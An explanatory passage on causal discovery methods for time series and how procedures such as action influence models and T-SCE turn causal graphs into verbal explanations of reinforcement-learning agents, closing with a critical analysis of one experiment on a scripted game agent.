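Suppose u and e are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and v = u + e. Here u causes v. If we predict v from u, the best coefficient is 1 and the error is e, which is independent of u.

If we predict u from v instead, the best coefficient is 0.5. When v is 2 or −2, the prediction is exactly right. When v is 0, it is either too high or too low by 1. The errors are uncorrelated with v, but their size depends on v, so they are not independent of it. We can therefore conclude that this direction is wrong.

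With Gaussian noise, both causal directions look equally good, because least squares always makes the errors uncorrelated with the predictor, and uncorrelated variables with a joint normal distribution are also independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that their method "is likely to fail completely" when the noise is Gaussian or very close to it.

With many features, trying every causal order would take too long, since 15 features have about 1.3 trillion orders. LiNGAM instead uses independent component analysis, which searches for weighted sums of the features that are as independent of one another as possible. These sums estimate the noise terms, and the ban on loops determines which one belongs to which feature. *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) builds the order one feature at a time. It finds the feature that is most independent of the errors left when it predicts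 the others, places it first, subtracts its effects and repeats.

Hyvärinen and colleagues tested a related version of their method on daily returns from four stock markets. It found same-day arrows from Tokyo and Hong Kong to New York. These directions are plausible because the Asian markets trade earlier in the day, and the algorithm had no information about trading hours. In simulations with five variables and non-zero effects between 0.05 and 0.5, the staged method's typical error in a coefficient was about 0.1 with 100 time steps and 0.03 with 1,000. An episode of 30 steps would therefore give very rough estimates.

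### A case where the methods disagree

Let T be the traffic around a self-driving car and C how cautiously the car drives, both measured as differences from their averages. Suppose that

Tₜ = 0.8Tₜ₋₁ + uₜ
Cₜ = 0.5Tₜ + vₜ,

where u and v are independent non-Gaussian noise. The car responds to the current traffic only, but traffic changes slowly.

The VAR predicts each variable only from values at the previous step. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Cₜ = 0.4Tₜ₋₁ + 0.5uₜ + vₜ, so with enough data the VAR estimates an effect of 0.4 from traffic to caution one step later. This effect passes a Granger test, and Lasso keeps it if λ is small enough.

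VARLiNGAM starts with the same lagged coefficient of 0.4. The residuals are uₜ for traffic and 0.5uₜ + vₜ for caution, and LiNGAM finds an effect of 0.5 from the first to the second. The entry of B₁ from traffic to caution is then 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0. VARLiNGAM therefore reports an effect of 0.5 within the time step and no effect at lag one, which matches the true equations.

The VAR's number is still useful. If somebody added one unit of traffic at the previous step, caution would rise by 0.4 now, because 0.8 of that unit would still be on the road. But if they cleared the extra traffic before the car's next decision, caution would not change. The explanation "the car is cautious because traffic was heavy a moment ago" therefore predicts well but describes the policy incorrectly.

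Suppose a researcher keeps only arrows between different time steps. The Granger graph still has its arrow of 0.4. If the researcher deletes B₀ from VARLiNGAM's output, no arrow from traffic to caution remains, even though traffic is the only recorded cause of caution. If the researcher instead fixes B₀ at zero from the start, B₁ = M₁ and the method is an ordinary VAR. Dhami and Kersting excluded instantaneous effects, which removed what distinguishes VARLiNGAM from the other two methods and may have removed real causes from its graphs.

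Ignoring instantaneous effects can also create false arrows. Hyvärinen and colleagues give an example in which x₁ affects x₂ and x₂ affects x₃, all within one step, and each feature also depends on its own past. Fitting a VAR then gives a direct delayed effect of x₁ on x₃ that doesn't exist. They prove that a VAR never reverses the causal order if the features follow the same order at every lag. Agents' logs don't meet this condition, because the state affects the action and the action affects the next state.

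### VARLiNGAM on an agent's log

Yes-or-no features are not Gaussian, but they break VARLiNGAM's assumption that the error is independent of the cause. If the power-up raises the probability of an attack from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of the error falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The error then depends on the cause even when the direction is right, so comparing the two directions is no longer a reliable test. Hyvärinen and colleagues also note that non-linear effects can produce non-Gaussian residuals even if the original noise was Gaussian, so finding non-Gaussian residuals doesn't show that the model is correct.

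The method also needs each feature to have some noise of its own. If the car's caution were always exactly half the traffic level, each would predict the other perfectly and the data would fit both directions. This can happen in practice because many trained agents always choose the same action in the same state. We know that the agent observes before it acts, so we can set that direction by hand. The noise is more useful for finding the direction of arrows between two state features in the same row, where we may not know the order.

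### PCMCI and DYNOTEARS

PCMCI, which Runge and colleagues published in 2019, uses tests of conditional independence. For each feature, it starts with every past value as a possible cause and removes those that add no information beyond stronger candidates. It then tests each possible arrow from X to Y again while holding constant the remaining candidate causes of both. Including the causes of X reduces the false positives that arise when features change slowly, as they do in most games. The researcher can choose a linear test, a non-linear test or one for categorical data. The original version finds only delayed effects, but a later version, PCMCI+, also finds instantaneous ones.

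Tests of this kind rely on faithfulness, the assumption that features are independent only when the graph implies it. Gong and colleagues show that this assumption can fail when a direct effect and an indirect one cancel exactly. A good controller may produce this cancellation by design. For example, if an agent driving a car presses the accelerator just enough to keep the speed constant on every hill, slope and speed are uncorrelated even though slope affects speed.

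*Behaviour Modelling of Social Animals via Causal Structure Discovery* (Gendron, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied PCMCI to logs of meerkat behaviour at Wellington Zoo, which recorded actions such as digging or carrying a pup. PCMCI alone predicted the next behaviour correctly 28.7% of the time. Feeding its graph to a neural network raised this to 58.8%, compared with 56.5% for a standard sequence network without the graph. The true causal graph of meerkat behaviour is unknown, so these scores measure prediction and don't show whether the graph's arrows are correct.

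DYNOTEARS fits the instantaneous and delayed effects together. It extends NOTEARS, a 2018 algorithm for data without a time order. NOTEARS uses a smooth function of the coefficients that is zero only when the arrows contain no loop, so a computer can improve the whole graph gradually instead of searching through separate graphs. DYNOTEARS applies this condition only to the arrows within a time step, since delayed arrows can't form a loop. It minimises the squared errors plus a Lasso penalty on both sets of coefficients.

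DYNOTEARS scores a graph by squared errors, so the choice of units can change the direction of an instantaneous arrow. In the traffic example, if u and v each have a variance of 1 and we ignore the penalty, the total error variance is 1 + 1 = 2 for the true direction and 1.25 + 0.8 = 2.05 for the reverse, so DYNOTEARS picks the true direction. Measuring traffic in units half as large multiplies its error variance by four. The totals become 4 + 1 = 5 and 1.25 + 3.2 = 4.45, so DYNOTEARS picks the reverse direction, although the car's behaviour is the same.

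In their standard forms, all five methods below assume that the log contains every confounder and that the same rules hold throughout.

| Method | Further assumptions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Granger test on a VAR | Linear effects with a delay of at least one step; independent errors of constant size for the F-test | A p-value for each ordered pair of features and a coefficient for each lag |
| Lasso | Linear, delayed effects; few true causes; no false feature that breaks the Irrepresentable Condition | Delayed effects, many exactly zero and the rest shrunk; no p-values |
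| VARLiNGAM | Linear effects; independent, non-Gaussian noise; no loops within a step | Delayed and instantaneous effects |
| PCMCI | Faithfulness; delayed effects only; a test that suits the data | Delayed arrows, each with a strength and a p-value |
| DYNOTEARS | Linear effects; no loops within a step; units that make the noise similar in size across features | Delayed and instantaneous effects, many exactly zero |

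## How is a causal graph turned into an explanation in words?

A discovery method returns a table of coefficients. With 15 features and a lag of one, the table has 225 coefficients, too many to show someone who wants to know why the agent attacked. An explanation procedure selects the arrows relevant to the question and turns them into a sentence. Madumal and colleagues follow the arrows forward from the action to the reward. In *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) follow them backward from an event to its causes. Dhami and Kersting adapted this backward procedure to Killer's log.

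### Action influence models

The expert who draws an action influence model labels its arrows with actions. A feature has a separate equation for each action that affects it. In Madumal and colleagues' graph for StarCraft II, for example, the equation for the number of army units uses the numbers of supply depots and barracks and applies only when the agent trains marines. The last features in the graph, the enemy units and buildings destroyed, stand for the reward.

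To learn the equations during training, the program stores each action with the states before and after it. It then uses each stored step to update only that action's equations, which any regression method can fit.

To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the procedure starts at the feature that the action changes and follows the arrows to the reward. Here the chain runs from supply depots to army units to destroyed units and buildings. A long chain would overwhelm the reader, so the minimal explanation keeps only the first feature and the last link. The first feature gives the immediate reason, and the last link shows the goal, which psychologists have found people treat as the most important part of explaining an action. The supply depot chain is short enough to keep whole. If the agent could also train workers, who build the depots, the chain would run from workers to supply depots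 to army units to destroyed units, and the minimal explanation would leave out the depots.

A "why not" question needs a comparison. In one example, the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and someone asks why it didn't build more barracks. Madumal and colleagues use the model to work out a state in which barracks would have been the better choice. That state has three supply depots instead of one, and this difference is the explanation. The printed answer is that the agent wanted more supply depots because its goal was to destroy more units and buildings. This is less informative because it leaves out both depot numbers.

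Madumal and colleagues tested their models by using them to predict what trained agents would do next. For each equation, the program calculated how much the feature was about to change, then predicted the action whose equation gave the largest change. This method assumes that a good agent takes the action with the largest effect. With the best regression method for each environment, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and 86.0% in CartPole, a pole-balancing task with two actions, where random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy in three other environments was between 69% and 75%. The lowest score was 56.9%, for a walking robot whose continuous actions the model can't represent well.

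They also tested the explanations on 120 people, who watched recordings of a trained agent playing StarCraft II. Participants could ask "why" and "why not" questions about five clips, and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new ones. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so somebody who never guessed would score 8 out of 16. There were four groups of 30:

| Explanation | Average score |
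|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Features that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| Action influence model with more detailed actions | 10.20 |

The standard action influence model did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the list of features (p = 0.034). Results with the detailed version didn't differ significantly from those of any other group. Participants found the standard causal explanations more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the lists of features, but they didn't report understanding the agent significantly better or trust it significantly more. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction, or that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

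### Adding the policy and the next action

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that these models explain why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it. It proposes adding a decision tree trained to imitate the policy. The tree tests one feature after another until it reaches an action. In all six environments, the tree predicted the agents' actions better than the earlier equations did, by between less than one percentage point in a lunar-landing task and 19 points in MountainCar, where a car has to climb out of a valley.

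The explanation keeps only the features on the tree's path that also lie on the causal chain from the action to the reward. In one example, the tree's output is to build a supply depot, based on the number of army units and the number of barracks. The barracks are not on the chain from supply depots to the reward, so the explanation mentions only the army units. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the removed features are causally irrelevant. But the chain contains only arrows out of the action, and the agent's choice depends on the arrows into it. If the tree imitates the policy accurately, the number of barracks helped to determine the choice, so the explanation omits a real reason for it.

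A distal action is a later action that the current one makes possible. When 30 people wrote 240 explanations of how StarCraft II agents behaved, they often mentioned what the agent would do later, such as building barracks so that it could train soldiers. A distal explanation therefore includes this later action, which a neural network predicts from the recent states and actions. A typical answer is that the agent trained marines because it had fewer units than the ideal 18 and needed more to attack.

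In one study, 90 people each saw three tasks, one without explanations, one with explanations from an action influence model and one with distal explanations. In two of the tasks, they predicted a trained agent's next action. They were right 60% and 80% of the time with distal explanations, compared with 50% and 71% with action influence explanations, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the third task, they had to help the agent build something and choose their own next action. They scored 81% with distal explanations and 50% with action influence explanations, a clear difference, presumably because knowing what the agent is preparing for is most useful to someone who has to help it.

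Distal explanations still need an expert's graph, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names as their shortcoming.

### "Because", "although" and "mostly"

Structural Causal Explanation (SCE), a procedure by Zečević and colleagues, works with any graph that has a number on each arrow, including one estimated from data. Their main example is an imaginary patient called Hans, whose values are 93.8 for age, 58.8 for food habits, 2.6 for health and 26.2 for mobility. In their graph, age affects food habits and health, food habits affect health, and health affects mobility. Every effect is positive except the effect of age on health.

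The user asks, "Why is Hans's mobility bad?" The procedure first checks that the question is valid by comparing Hans's mobility with the population's. The average is 35.6 and Hans scored 26.2, so his mobility counts as bad.

Next, the procedure finds the direct causes of mobility and chooses a word for each. The choice depends on the sign of the coefficient and on whether cause and effect lie on the same side of their averages:

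| Coefficient | Same side | Opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | because | although |
| Negative | although | because |

Hans's health and mobility are both below average and the coefficient linking them is positive, so his mobility is bad *because* his health is bad. The procedure then explains his health. His age is above average, his health is below average, and the coefficient is negative, so age also gets *because*. His food habits are above average and their coefficient is positive, so they should have improved his health and get *although*. When a feature has several causes, the procedure also adds *mostly* to the one with the largest coefficient in absolute value, which here is age.

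The procedure repeats these steps for the causes of each cause until it reaches features that have no causes. It skips the arrow from age to food habits because it has already mentioned both as causes of health. The resulting explanation is that Hans's mobility is bad because of his bad health, mostly due to his age, although he eats well. The rule from Dhami and Kersting is the better one to program, because the formula in the 2021 paper gives the opposite words for age and food habits, contradicting the paper's own example.

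"Mostly" doesn't mean that a cause contributed most in this case, because the rule ignores how unusual the patient's values are. Suppose all features are standardised and the coefficients on health are −0.6 for age and 0.4 for food habits. A patient is 0.1 units above average in age and 2 units below average in food habits. His age lowers his health by 0.06 and his diet lowers it by 0.8, yet SCE would attribute his bad health mostly to his age. Multiplying each coefficient by the patient's distance from the average would fix this.

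### Explanations over time

SCE was designed for data without a time order. Dhami and Kersting extended it to time series and called the result T-SCE. When every feature can have causes at several earlier steps, a single nested sentence soon becomes unreadable. T-SCE therefore builds an explanation tree, then writes one sentence for each feature that needs explaining.

The question forms the root of the tree. For a retrospective answer, the procedure attaches the direct causes below it, then the causes of those causes, and so on. Each entry records the feature, the time step, the context and the words from the rule. The procedure doesn't add the same feature at the same time step twice, but with 15 features at a lag of one, the tree could still gain 15 entries for every step into the past. The user therefore sets a maximum depth and can also limit the width by ignoring coefficients below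 a threshold or keeping only the few largest at each point.

The procedure then merges repeated reasons. In a new version of the Hans example, each feature also depends on its own value a year earlier. Hans's health is below average in two successive years for the same reasons (poor health the year before and high age, despite good nutrition), so one sentence covers both years. His nutrition is also above average in both years, but for different reasons. Good nutrition a year earlier is one of the causes this year, whereas last year his nutrition was good despite being poor the year before. These reasons need separate sentences, even though the equations are the same in both years and his values differ only because of random noise. Dhami and Kersting suggest an option for merging reasons across such interruptions when the data are noisy.

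Merging is very useful because an agent may pursue one target for many steps. When Killer heads for the enemy for six actions in a row, one sentence explains all six.

An anticipative answer follows the arrows the other way, from the feature in the question to its effects. The later values are unknown while the episode is running, so the procedure can't apply the rule for "because" and "although". Instead, it labels each effect positive or negative using only the sign of its coefficient.

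T-SCE can also switch between graphs. For Killer, it checks which objects are on the board to decide which context's graph applies. Once the player has collected the power-up, T-SCE switches from the graph for "the power-up and the enemy both exist" to the one for "only the enemy exists". The explanation can then change in the middle of an episode because T-SCE is using a different table of coefficients.

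### Two phrases about the goal

CoinRunner's episodes vary in length whatever the agent does, so Dhami and Kersting dropped the comparison with a population average. For yes-or-no features, a why-question is valid if the feature is true at that moment. The rule compares the values of cause and effect directly. If the coefficient is positive, equal values give "because" and different values give "although", and if it is negative, the words swap. When the cause is a number, such as the score, the procedure uses only the sign of the coefficient.

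One question was why the player ran into the goal. With the graph from VARLiNGAM, the answer included these two reasons:

- "Although the player had already collected the power-up." The coefficient is −0.015. The player had the power-up (1) and ran into the goal (1). The values are equal and the coefficient is negative, so the word is "although".
- "Because the game is not terminated." The coefficient is −0.011. The game was not over (0) and the player ran into the goal (1). The values differ and the coefficient is negative, so the word is "because".

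These coefficients are tiny when read as probabilities. Having the power-up lowers the predicted chance of reaching the goal at the next step by 1.5 percentage points. Nothing in Killer's script makes the player less likely to enter the goal once it has the power-up, so the "although" doesn't correspond to any part of the policy. The second reason is true but nearly useless, because the player can't move at all after the game ends, so it would be just as true of every other move. The same answer attributes the move "mostly" to the fact that the player had targeted the goal, which is sensible, but even that coefficient is only 0.055.

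### What the wording hides

The wording depends on the sign of each coefficient but not its size, so a coefficient of 0.01 produces the same "because" as one of 0.5. Limiting the number of causes doesn't solve this, since a user who asks for the four largest will get four even if three are negligible. Dhami and Kersting print the coefficients in brackets in some of their answers, which helps, but they don't give a margin of error.

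The margin matters most for small coefficients, because their estimates can easily change sign, which reverses the meaning of the explanation. Suppose the true coefficient for the power-up is −0.015 and estimates from different sets of 500 episodes vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.015. About one set in six would then give a positive estimate, and the explanation would be that the player ran into the goal *because* it had collected the power-up. A more reliable procedure would drop any reason whose coefficient has an uncertain sign.

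"Because" also refers to a single arrow, whose effect can have the opposite sign from the total effect. In the time-series version of the Hans example, nutrition is 0.5 × age and health is −0.2 × age + 0.6 × nutrition, apart from noise and some carry-over from the year before. One extra unit of age lowers health by 0.2 directly but raises it by 0.3 through nutrition. If Hans had been ten years younger, his health would eventually have settled one point lower. Yet T-SCE reports that his health is bad because of his high age. That is correct for the direct arrow, but a reader who takes it as a counterfactual would wrongly conclude that a younger Hans would be healthier.

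A confounder can also switch the word between "because" and "although". Zečević and colleagues discuss a patient with a large kidney stone who did not recover after percutaneous surgery, which removes the stone through a small puncture. Overall, 83% of patients recovered after this operation and 78% after open surgery. But the percutaneous patients more often had small stones, which are easier to treat. Among patients with small stones, 87% recovered after percutaneous surgery and 93% after open surgery, and among those with large stones, 69% and 73% did. A coefficient based on the overall rates is positive, so the explanation says the patient failed to recover *although* he had the percutaneous operation. Comparing patients with similar stones makes the coefficient negative and changes the word to *because*. Zečević and colleagues' sample answer uses "although", even though their graph includes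 stone size.

SCE doesn't handle hidden confounders. If nobody had recorded the size of the stone, the answer would leave it out. Zečević and colleagues suggest that a future version could add "because of an unknown reason", but this would require some evidence that a cause is missing.

They also prove that SCE can explain the output of any algorithm for learning causal graphs. The proof is short because SCE only needs a table of numbers. It doesn't guarantee that the explanation will be correct. When they ran NOTEARS on Hans's data, the resulting answer attributed his bad health mostly to his good food habits, and it read as fluently as the correct one. NOTEARS assumes linear effects, but the data contained non-linear ones, so it estimated the wrong sign for one arrow and added another that doesn't exist.

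Zečević and colleagues see such mistakes as useful, because a doctor who reads the answer can tell the programmer to correct the graph. Zhang and colleagues plan to let experts edit the causal graphs of trained agents and simulate how the policy would change. The mistake about Hans is easy to spot because everybody knows that good food doesn't ruin people's health. In a survey by Zečević and colleagues, 22 people judged the causal relationships in four everyday examples without seeing any data, and their most common graphs led to essentially the correct explanations. The survey didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone, but it shows how much people can contribute from general knowledge. They know much less about a trained agent, so an answer that names the wrong cause may sound reasonable to them.

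All these procedures fill in templates, so the prose is clumsy, but the reader can trace every clause to an arrow in the graph. A language model could write more naturally. Aryan and Liu (2025), in *Causal Reflection with Language Models*, propose using one to translate a causal model's output into explanations, though they describe their work as theoretical groundwork. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to a practical method, but its language model describes a path through a decision tree that imitates the policy, so the explanation doesn't come from a causal graph. A language model may also add a plausible reason that isn't in the graph or tree it was given, so someone would have to check its text against the arrows or branches.

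## Do the methods give the same reasons for the same action?

In *Causal Explanations Over Time*, Rödling, Zečević, Dhami and Kersting asked three questions about Killer's behaviour and answered each one with graphs from Lasso, VARLiNGAM and the Granger test. The methods always agree on the first reason, that the player was already heading that way, but it isn't very informative. Of the 14 different reasons in the answers, counted separately for each question, only four appear for all three methods. Lasso and the Granger test give almost the same answers, but VARLiNGAM's are quite different.

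### The experiment

Killer is a hand-written script, not a trained agent. Its rule has three cases, which are also the three contexts of the log:

- If the power-up and the enemy both exist, go to the power-up.
- If the enemy exists and the power-up doesn't, go to the enemy.
- If neither exists, go to the goal.

The rule does not involve coins, and Killer rarely departs from it. The log covers 500 episodes. The features in the printed answers are the player's target (enemy, power-up, coin or goal), what it has collided with (enemy, coin or goal), which objects exist (enemy, power-up or coin), whether it has collected the power-up or killed the enemy, whether the game is over, and the score. All except the score are yes-or-no, and none is a position or a distance. Events span several rows of the log. The player first targets an object, then collides with it, and the object is gone in the next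 row.

Rödling and colleagues fitted all three methods at a lag of one, without instantaneous effects, and kept the Granger coefficients that were significant at p < 0.05. They chose the Lasso penalty by five-fold cross-validation and left the default settings of the VARLiNGAM software almost unchanged. They averaged over episodes to get one graph for each method and context, nine in all, and T-SCE used the graph for the current context to produce each answer.

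### The reasons side by side

The table shows the reasons for each action, all taken from the previous time step. The numbers are coefficients, which Rödling and colleagues didn't print for the first question.

| Question | Lasso | VARLiNGAM | Granger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the player target the enemy? | Mostly because it was already targeting the enemy; because it had not hit the enemy; because the power-up was gone; because it had collected the power-up | Because it was already targeting the enemy; because it had not hit the enemy; because the enemy existed | Mostly because it was already targeting the enemy; because it had not hit the enemy; because it had collected the power-up; because the power-up was gone |
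| Why did it hit the enemy? | Because it was targeting the enemy (0.056) | Mostly because it was targeting the enemy (0.059); because it had not hit the enemy (−0.02); because the enemy existed (0.015); although it had not hit the coin (0.014) | Because it was targeting the enemy (0.04) |
| Why did it run into the goal? | Because it was targeting the goal (0.044) | Mostly because it was targeting the goal (0.055); because it had killed the enemy (0.017); because the game was not over (−0.011); although it had collected the power-up (−0.015) | Mostly because it was targeting the goal (0.023); because the coin existed (0.01) |

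Rödling and colleagues don't grade these answers, but we can do so because we know Killer's rule.

### Why did the player target the enemy?

According to the script, the player targets the enemy because the power-up is gone and the enemy exists. Lasso and the Granger test give only the power-up's absence as the reason, and VARLiNGAM gives only the enemy's existence.

The answers from Lasso and the Granger test are a little better than this suggests, because they include the reason that the player "had not hit the enemy". Killer reacts to whether the enemy exists now, but the graphs contain only the values from one step earlier. An enemy that existed one step ago still exists now unless the player has just hit it. "Had not hit the enemy" therefore stands in for "the enemy still exists", and together with "the power-up was gone" it comes close to the full rule. But a reader who doesn't know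 the script is unlikely to work this out.

The first reason, that the player was already targeting the enemy, explains very little, because Killer's rule doesn't depend on its last target. If a programmer forced the player to head for the coin for one step, it would turn back to the enemy on the next step, because the power-up would still be gone and the enemy would still be there.

It also fails to explain the player's turn towards the enemy, where an explanation would be most useful. The answers for actions 23 to 28 all give the reason that the player was targeting the enemy one step earlier. If the player turned towards the enemy at action 23, this reason is false for that action. If it turned earlier, the answers leave out the turn.

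T-SCE's rule could give a strange explanation of the turn itself. Suppose the power-up disappears and the player turns in the same row of the log. One row earlier, the power-up still existed, and the player had not collected it and was not targeting the enemy. The rule would then change three of Lasso's four reasons from "because" to "although", including the one that matches the script. This depends on how the log lines up targets and objects, which Rödling and colleagues don't describe.

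### Why did it hit the enemy and the goal?

The collisions are easier to explain. The player hits the enemy because it is heading for the enemy and is close enough to reach it. All three methods identify the player's heading as a cause, but they couldn't identify its closeness unless the log contained the distance between the player and the enemy.

VARLiNGAM adds three more reasons for hitting the enemy. The first is that the enemy exists, which is a real condition but an obvious one. The second, that the player hadn't already hit the enemy, is also obvious. The third, "although it had not hit the coin", implies that hitting the coin would have made the collision more likely, and nothing in the script supports this.

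For running into the goal, all three methods again find that the player was heading there. VARLiNGAM also includes "because it had killed the enemy", which is close to the script's reason for choosing the goal. Strictly, the arrow should go from the kill to targeting the goal, since the kill makes no further difference once the player is on its way. But of all the reasons given, this one is the most informative about Killer's policy.

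The Granger test's second reason, that the coin existed, is wrong because Killer doesn't look at coins. Its coefficient is only 0.01, but that is almost half the 0.023 for targeting the goal, so the reader has no obvious way to tell that only targeting the goal is a real reason.

Chance alone doesn't explain the coin's result very well. If the coin had no effect and the test worked as intended, the coin would pass in about 25 of 500 episodes. Counting the other episodes as zero, those 25 would need an average coefficient of 0.2 to produce an overall average of 0.01, but chance results should be positive about as often as negative. It seems more likely that something in the data or the fitting favours a positive sign, but the published details don't show what.

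### A player that makes a mistake

T-SCE is more useful in a second example. Rödling and colleagues compare two players, Mario and Luigi, that follow the same script. Mario heads for the enemy with the power-up, but during actions 10 to 15 Luigi mistakenly heads for the enemy without it, and would lose the game if he reached the enemy. T-SCE's explanation for Luigi is that he was heading for the enemy mainly because he had already been doing so, "even though the player had not collected the powerup".

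The "even though" draws attention to what is unusual about Luigi's situation, which would help a person debugging the agent. It follows from the same rule that produced Mario's "because". But the sentence doesn't explain the mistake. Luigi turned the wrong way because the script occasionally takes a different action at random, and the graph has no feature for this. A reader could easily conclude that the agent knew the risk and attacked anyway.

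### Do the effects match the rules of the game?

Rödling and colleagues also list what each action leads to one step later. We can check these effects against the rules of the game as well as Killer's script. For the two collisions, they are:

| Effect one step later | Lasso | VARLiNGAM | Granger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After hitting the enemy** | | | |
| Score | 4.338 | 4.331 | 4.458 |
| Enemy killed | 0.483 | not listed | 0.486 |
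| Enemy exists | −0.479 | not listed | −0.486 |
| Targeting the goal | −0.197 | −0.38 | −0.24 |
| Targeting the enemy | −0.182 | −0.235 | −0.201 |
| Targeting the coin | −0.029 | not listed | −0.04 |
| Power-up exists | not listed | 0.23 | not listed |
| Targeting the power-up | not listed | 0.15 | not listed |
| Power-up collected | not listed | −0.219 | not listed |
| **After hitting the goal** | | | |
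| Game over | 0.518 | 0.505 | 0.577 |
| Score | 0.029 | not listed | 0.026 |
| Targeting the goal | −0.377 | −0.374 | −0.434 |
| Targeting the coin | −0.041 | −0.055 | −0.054 |
| Enemy killed | not listed | 0.012 | not listed |
| Enemy exists | not listed | −0.018 | not listed |
| Targeting the enemy | not listed | −0.014 | not listed |

The estimated effects on the score are consistent with the 9-point bonus for hitting the enemy with the power-up. Lasso gives hitting the enemy an effect of 0.483 on killing it, and 9 × 0.483 = 4.35, very close to the 4.338 it gives for the effect on the score. For the Granger test, 9 × 0.486 = 4.37, compared with 4.458. These matches also suggest that, in the log, Killer almost never hit the enemy without the power-up. Such a collision takes the score down to −20, so even a few would have pulled the average well below 9 points per kill.

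However, both effects are about half as large as they should be. With the power-up, hitting the enemy always kills it and always earns 9 points, so the coefficients should be 1 and 9. Reaching the goal always ends the game, but the methods estimate that effect at 0.505 to 0.577. Someone who read these numbers as probabilities would think an attack with the power-up succeeds only half the time.

At least two explanations are possible. The log may record each collision in two consecutive rows, with the consequences following only the second. Or about half of the episodes may have contributed a zero to the average, for example because they contained no collision in that context. Either would halve both the score and the kill, and would affect all three methods.

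The most obvious mistake is VARLiNGAM's coefficient of +0.23 for the effect of hitting the enemy on the power-up's existence, since nothing in the rules brings a power-up back. According to VARLiNGAM, the collision also makes the player more likely to target the power-up and less likely to have collected it, as though it had reversed part of the game. VARLiNGAM's list also omits the main effect, the enemy's death. T-SCE seems to have listed the six largest effects, and the smallest of VARLiNGAM's six is 0.15. If so, VARLiNGAM's coefficient for killing the enemy is below 0.15, less than a third of what the other methods found.

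All three methods report that hitting the enemy makes the player less likely to target the goal. This looks wrong, because the script sends the player to the goal next. The log may contain a row just after the collision that doesn't record the player as heading anywhere. If so, the negative sign would be correct for that step but misleading about the steps after it.

The effects of targeting the enemy have a similar problem. For both Lasso and the Granger test, one of these effects is a *lower* chance of killing the enemy at the next step. A kill takes two steps, first a collision and then the enemy's disappearance, so a player that is still approaching can't kill the enemy at the next step. But the player approaches in order to kill it. Looking only one step ahead can therefore give the wrong sign for the action's effect on the player's goal.

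### Why does VARLiNGAM disagree with the other two?

Rödling and colleagues don't investigate the differences between the methods. The explanations below are inferences from their settings and reported numbers, and nobody has tested them on this log.

The most likely source is the exclusion of instantaneous effects, which occur within a single time step. VARLiNGAM's delayed coefficients are meant to be read together with these effects, as in the example of traffic and a cautious car. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that including instantaneous effects can change the delayed coefficients "quite drastically". If Rödling and colleagues estimated both and then deleted the instantaneous ones, the remaining coefficients would no longer describe any variable's full effect.

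This could produce the returning power-up. VARLiNGAM calculates its delayed effects as B₁ = (I − B₀)M₁, where M₁ comes from the VAR and B₀ holds the instantaneous effects. Suppose that the VAR correctly finds no effect of the collision on the power-up and an effect of −0.486 on the enemy's existence, as in the Granger column. Suppose also that VARLiNGAM finds an instantaneous effect of b from "the enemy exists" to "the power-up exists". This arrow would be false, but it's an easy mistake to make, because both objects usually exist early in an episode and both are gone by the end. If no other instantaneous arrow matters, the delayed effect of the collision on the power-up is

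0 − b × (−0.486) = 0.486b.

When b is 0.47, this comes to 0.23, the published number. In the complete model, the error does not make the prediction worse, because the collision raises the chance that the power-up exists by 0.23 directly and lowers it by 0.47 × 0.486 = 0.23 through the enemy's disappearance, for a total effect of zero. Deleting the instantaneous arrow leaves only the direct increase of 0.23. An instantaneous effect of −0.45 from the enemy's existence to having collected the power-up would produce the −0.219 in the same way.

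The kill is missing for a similar reason. The score rises by 9 in the row where the enemy dies. If VARLiNGAM treated the kill as an instantaneous effect of the score, at 0.11 per point, the delayed effect of the collision on the kill would fall from 0.486 to 0.486 − 0.11 × 4.458, which is almost zero.

Alternatively, Rödling and colleagues may have fixed the instantaneous effects at zero before fitting. VARLiNGAM would then have been an ordinary VAR, and we would expect its results to be much closer to the Granger test's. The published coefficients are more consistent with the effects having been deleted after fitting, but nobody can confirm this without the estimates of those effects.

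### The missing constant

VARLiNGAM is the only method that gives "the enemy existed" as a reason, and it does so twice. This may be an artefact of the software rather than a success, because the Python package LiNGAM fits its initial VAR without a constant.

Suppose a context has 20 rows, the enemy exists in all of them, and the player hits it in one. A regression with a constant uses the constant to represent the average collision rate, 0.05, so the column for the enemy's existence adds nothing. Without a constant, that column gets the coefficient of 0.05 instead, because it is the only one that equals 1 in every row. T-SCE turns this into "because the enemy existed". If a different column had been the one that was always 1, T-SCE would have given that as the reason.

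Whether this happened depends on which package Rödling and colleagues used, which they don't specify. By default, LiNGAM prunes after the initial fit, refitting the equations with an adaptive Lasso and replacing the earlier coefficients, so the missing constant in the first regression would matter less. In causal-learn's *LiNGAM-based Methods*, which documents another Python implementation, the default is not to prune. "Default parameters" can therefore mean two procedures that give different graphs. VARLiNGAM's long lists of small coefficients are weak evidence that pruning was off, since they would be less surprising without it.

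### The contexts remove the evidence

A more basic problem is that all three methods have little to learn from. The contexts are the cases of Killer's rule, so the features in the rule hardly vary within any of them. The little variation there is must come mostly from the margin frames around each context, the noise that the researchers added and the lapses. The answers therefore depend heavily on the number of margin frames and the kind of noise, and Rödling and colleagues report neither. The kind of noise matters especially for VARLiNGAM, which infers causal directions from the shape of the noise. If a column hardly changes and the added noise is Gaussian, the column contains almost no information about direction.

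T-SCE still uses the reason for Killer's action, but only to choose the graph. To explain action 23, it first checks that the power-up is gone and the enemy exists, which is exactly the script's condition. It then answers using the coefficients for that context and leaves out the check. Adding "when the power-up is gone and the enemy exists" to the start of each explanation would have given the correct reason for every method. The methods would not have discovered that reason, though, because the researchers chose the contexts knowing the script.

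### Duplicates, rare events and cut-offs

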